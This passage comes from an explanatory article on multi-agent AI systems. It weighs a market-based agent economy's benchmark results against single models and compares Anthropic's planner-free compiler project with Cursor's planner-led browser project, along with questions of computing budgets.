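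The auction also differs from Hayek's tin market. In Qi and colleagues' model, all the agents see the same observation at each step, so a bid doesn't have to convey a fact that only one agent knows. Only one agent acts at a time, so the auction doesn't test whether agents can match simultaneous actions, as the two robots on the power line had to.

### Average runs and best runs

In this system's best-known result, a group of agents using the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved after training from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The same model working alone scored 51.9 per cent. John (2026) repeats this comparison in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from an institute where some of the researchers work.

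However, 57.0 per cent was the group's best run. The group's mean was 43.9 per cent, eight points below the single model. A best run can score much higher than a typical one by luck alone. If runs vary with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of five will on average be more than eleven points above the mean.

The single model's 51.9 per cent is also a published score, not a result from the same experiment. The conditions favoured the single model, because each agent in the group could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. The result therefore shows that training greatly improved a group of restricted agents, but not that the group usually outperformed one unrestricted agent.

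On financial research, the group averaged 52.5 per cent and a single agent scored 45 per cent. The test had only 20 questions, so the gap was one and a half questions. With 20 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points from chance alone.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The average fell to 48.0 per cent without the auction, to 33.5 per cent without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0 per cent without corrected versions of failed ones. On this test, replacing agents seems to matter far more than the auction, although the program chooses which agents to replace partly by their balances.

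Results on scientific questions were even noisier. The group averaged 8.5 per cent on another 20-question test, or fewer than two correct answers, with a best run of 20 per cent. A competing system of agents that learn from each other's experience averaged 1.8 per cent, with a best run of 5 per cent.

The results on two engineering tasks are more persuasive. In one, the agents wrote a program to reduce the cost of moving data between computing centres. The cost averaged 673 over three attempts, and the best was 657. A coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program got the cost down to 930, and the best of many attempts by a team without a market cost 999. In the other, a chip design task, the group scored 39.3 on a combined measure of energy and delay, where lower is better, while a single agent with the same model scored 43.1.

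Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with access to every tool would take over the market, and found that it did not. They added a generalist with all four tools to the financial group, where the other agents each had only one. The program briefly made more copies of the generalist, but the group soon went back to having just one, while two kinds of specialist each grew to between five and eight agents.

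### Two large programming projects

Engineers at Anthropic and Cursor have tried much longer tasks, in which many agents worked on one program for days or weeks. Carlini's agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler without an orchestrator. Lin's agents at Cursor wrote a web browser, with planners directing the work.

| | Compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | Each agent | Planners and sub-planners |
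| How long it took | Two weeks | Close to a week |
| Code produced | About 100,000 lines | More than a million lines |
| Main check on the work | Tests and an established compiler | Automated checks and a judge agent |

The projects differed in size and in how the work was checked, as well as in who chose the tasks. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, a commentary on both, gives the team sizes as 2,000 agents for the browser and 16 for the compiler. It says the checks on the browser included a strict programming language and comparisons of screenshots with working examples. The compiler team used an established compiler, which showed much more clearly where an error lay.

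Cursor and Carlini both tried agents of equal status, but only Carlini kept them. The way the agents claimed work may partly explain this. Cursor's agents had to wait for one another's locks, whereas an agent on Carlini's compiler team chose another task if the first was taken. Each compiler agent worked on its own copy of the program and merged its changes afterwards. The compiler team also had many separate tasks available, first from hundreds of failing tests and later from different open-source programs that the compiler had to handle. Agents have less need of a planner to create tasks when separate tasks are easy to find.

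Working without a planner had drawbacks. The agents often wrote code that already existed elsewhere in the program, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates and another the job of reviewing and improving the overall design. These agents looked at the whole program but didn't direct the others. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that prevented agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. The tests were a central check on what agents could submit, though there was still no planner assigning the work.

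The compiler could build a working version of Linux and passed 99 per cent of most test suites. It still needed another compiler for one part of booting Linux, and its output ran less efficiently than code from an established compiler with all optimisation switched off. Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers and programming languages, thought it resembled "a competent textbook implementation", according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the browser wasn't intended for outside users and that the team expected imperfections in its code.

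Better models account for some of the success. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler, but it took Opus 4.6 to produce one that could compile large programs. Fortune (2026) reports Cursor's view that newer models stay coherent for much longer. In its own account, however, Cursor ranks the agents' instructions above both the models and the software that coordinates the agents.

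Hierarchy didn't remove the need for equals to coordinate. Cursor later described a larger system that made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared program) per second at its peak, compared with about 1,000 per hour for the browser, although the number of commits doesn't measure the quality of the program. At this speed, the planners, who directed workers but were peers of one another, sometimes made incompatible decisions without knowing it, a failure that Cursor calls "split-brain design".

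The browser team had also used a central agent, called an integrator, to resolve conflicts between workers' changes. According to The Decoder, it created more bottlenecks than it removed. Cursor's engineers built several of the later system's coordination methods into the software that stores the shared program. Like Carlini's shared folder, that software connects the agents without planning their work.

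Planners may help because they divide the context, which has little to do with authority. The Decoder reports Cursor's view that large teams benefit more from this division than from working in parallel. Planners keep the overall design in their context, and workers read only what they need for one job. A single agent that tries to do both can run out of context or lose track of the design. Plushcap, summarising Cursor's work, reports that a single agent failed to build the browser because the task overwhelmed it.

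Researchers also disagree about which agents should have the strongest models. Cursor's later system used leading models as planners and cheaper ones for most of the coding. On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did better with strong workers than with a strong orchestrator, whichever of three companies' models they used. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42 per cent, against 32 per cent when every agent was strong. A planner may matter more for a large program, where dividing the work badly at the start affects months of work, than for a search in which the workers have to find the facts. But Cursor's teams and Kim's also used different models and budgets, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

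### More agents and more computing

Teams often use more computing than single agents, which can improve their results however they are controlled. Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but also that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent. Centralised teams and single agents had almost the same average success rate, at 46.3 and 46.6 per cent, but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

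If the budgets really were equal, the teams had a different disadvantage, because three agents sharing 4,800 tokens have 1,600 each and must use some of those for messages. Kim and colleagues give this as one reason why teams did badly at crafting, where keeping track of the steps used most of the budget before the agents could communicate. Some of the measured loss might therefore shrink with a larger budget.

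They also estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 rounds of reasoning per task, compared with seven for one agent, and conclude that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent once a team has more than three or four. This estimate extends a curve fitted to small teams that mostly debated or reported to an orchestrator. The 16 agents that worked on the compiler did not message each other and had a much larger budget. They read about two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of code.

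Lin describes the browser project at Cursor, in which agents wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. That is roughly ten times as much code as the compiler project produced, for at least several hundred times as many tokens. The browser's size is therefore poor evidence for planners, because a team without planners might also have written far more code with that many tokens. The comparison doesn't show that planners waste computing either, because the two products are too different.

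More computing doesn't always help. The orchestrator in *Why Coase needs Hayek* spent four times as much as the market but scored lower. It spent the extra money dividing tasks, criticising answers and revising them. The same $5.33 would have paid for three attempts at every task by the single model, with some money left for a judge.

The agents in *Economy of Minds* also had computing that some of their rivals lacked, because they practised on training tasks and repeated any task that bankrupted an agent. According to John, the researchers plan to compare three uses of an equal computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model more computing for each problem, and dividing the work among a larger group. This could show whether a group does better than a single model on the same budget. They would also have to give an orchestrator the same agents, budget and checks to find out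 whether the group needs a central planner.
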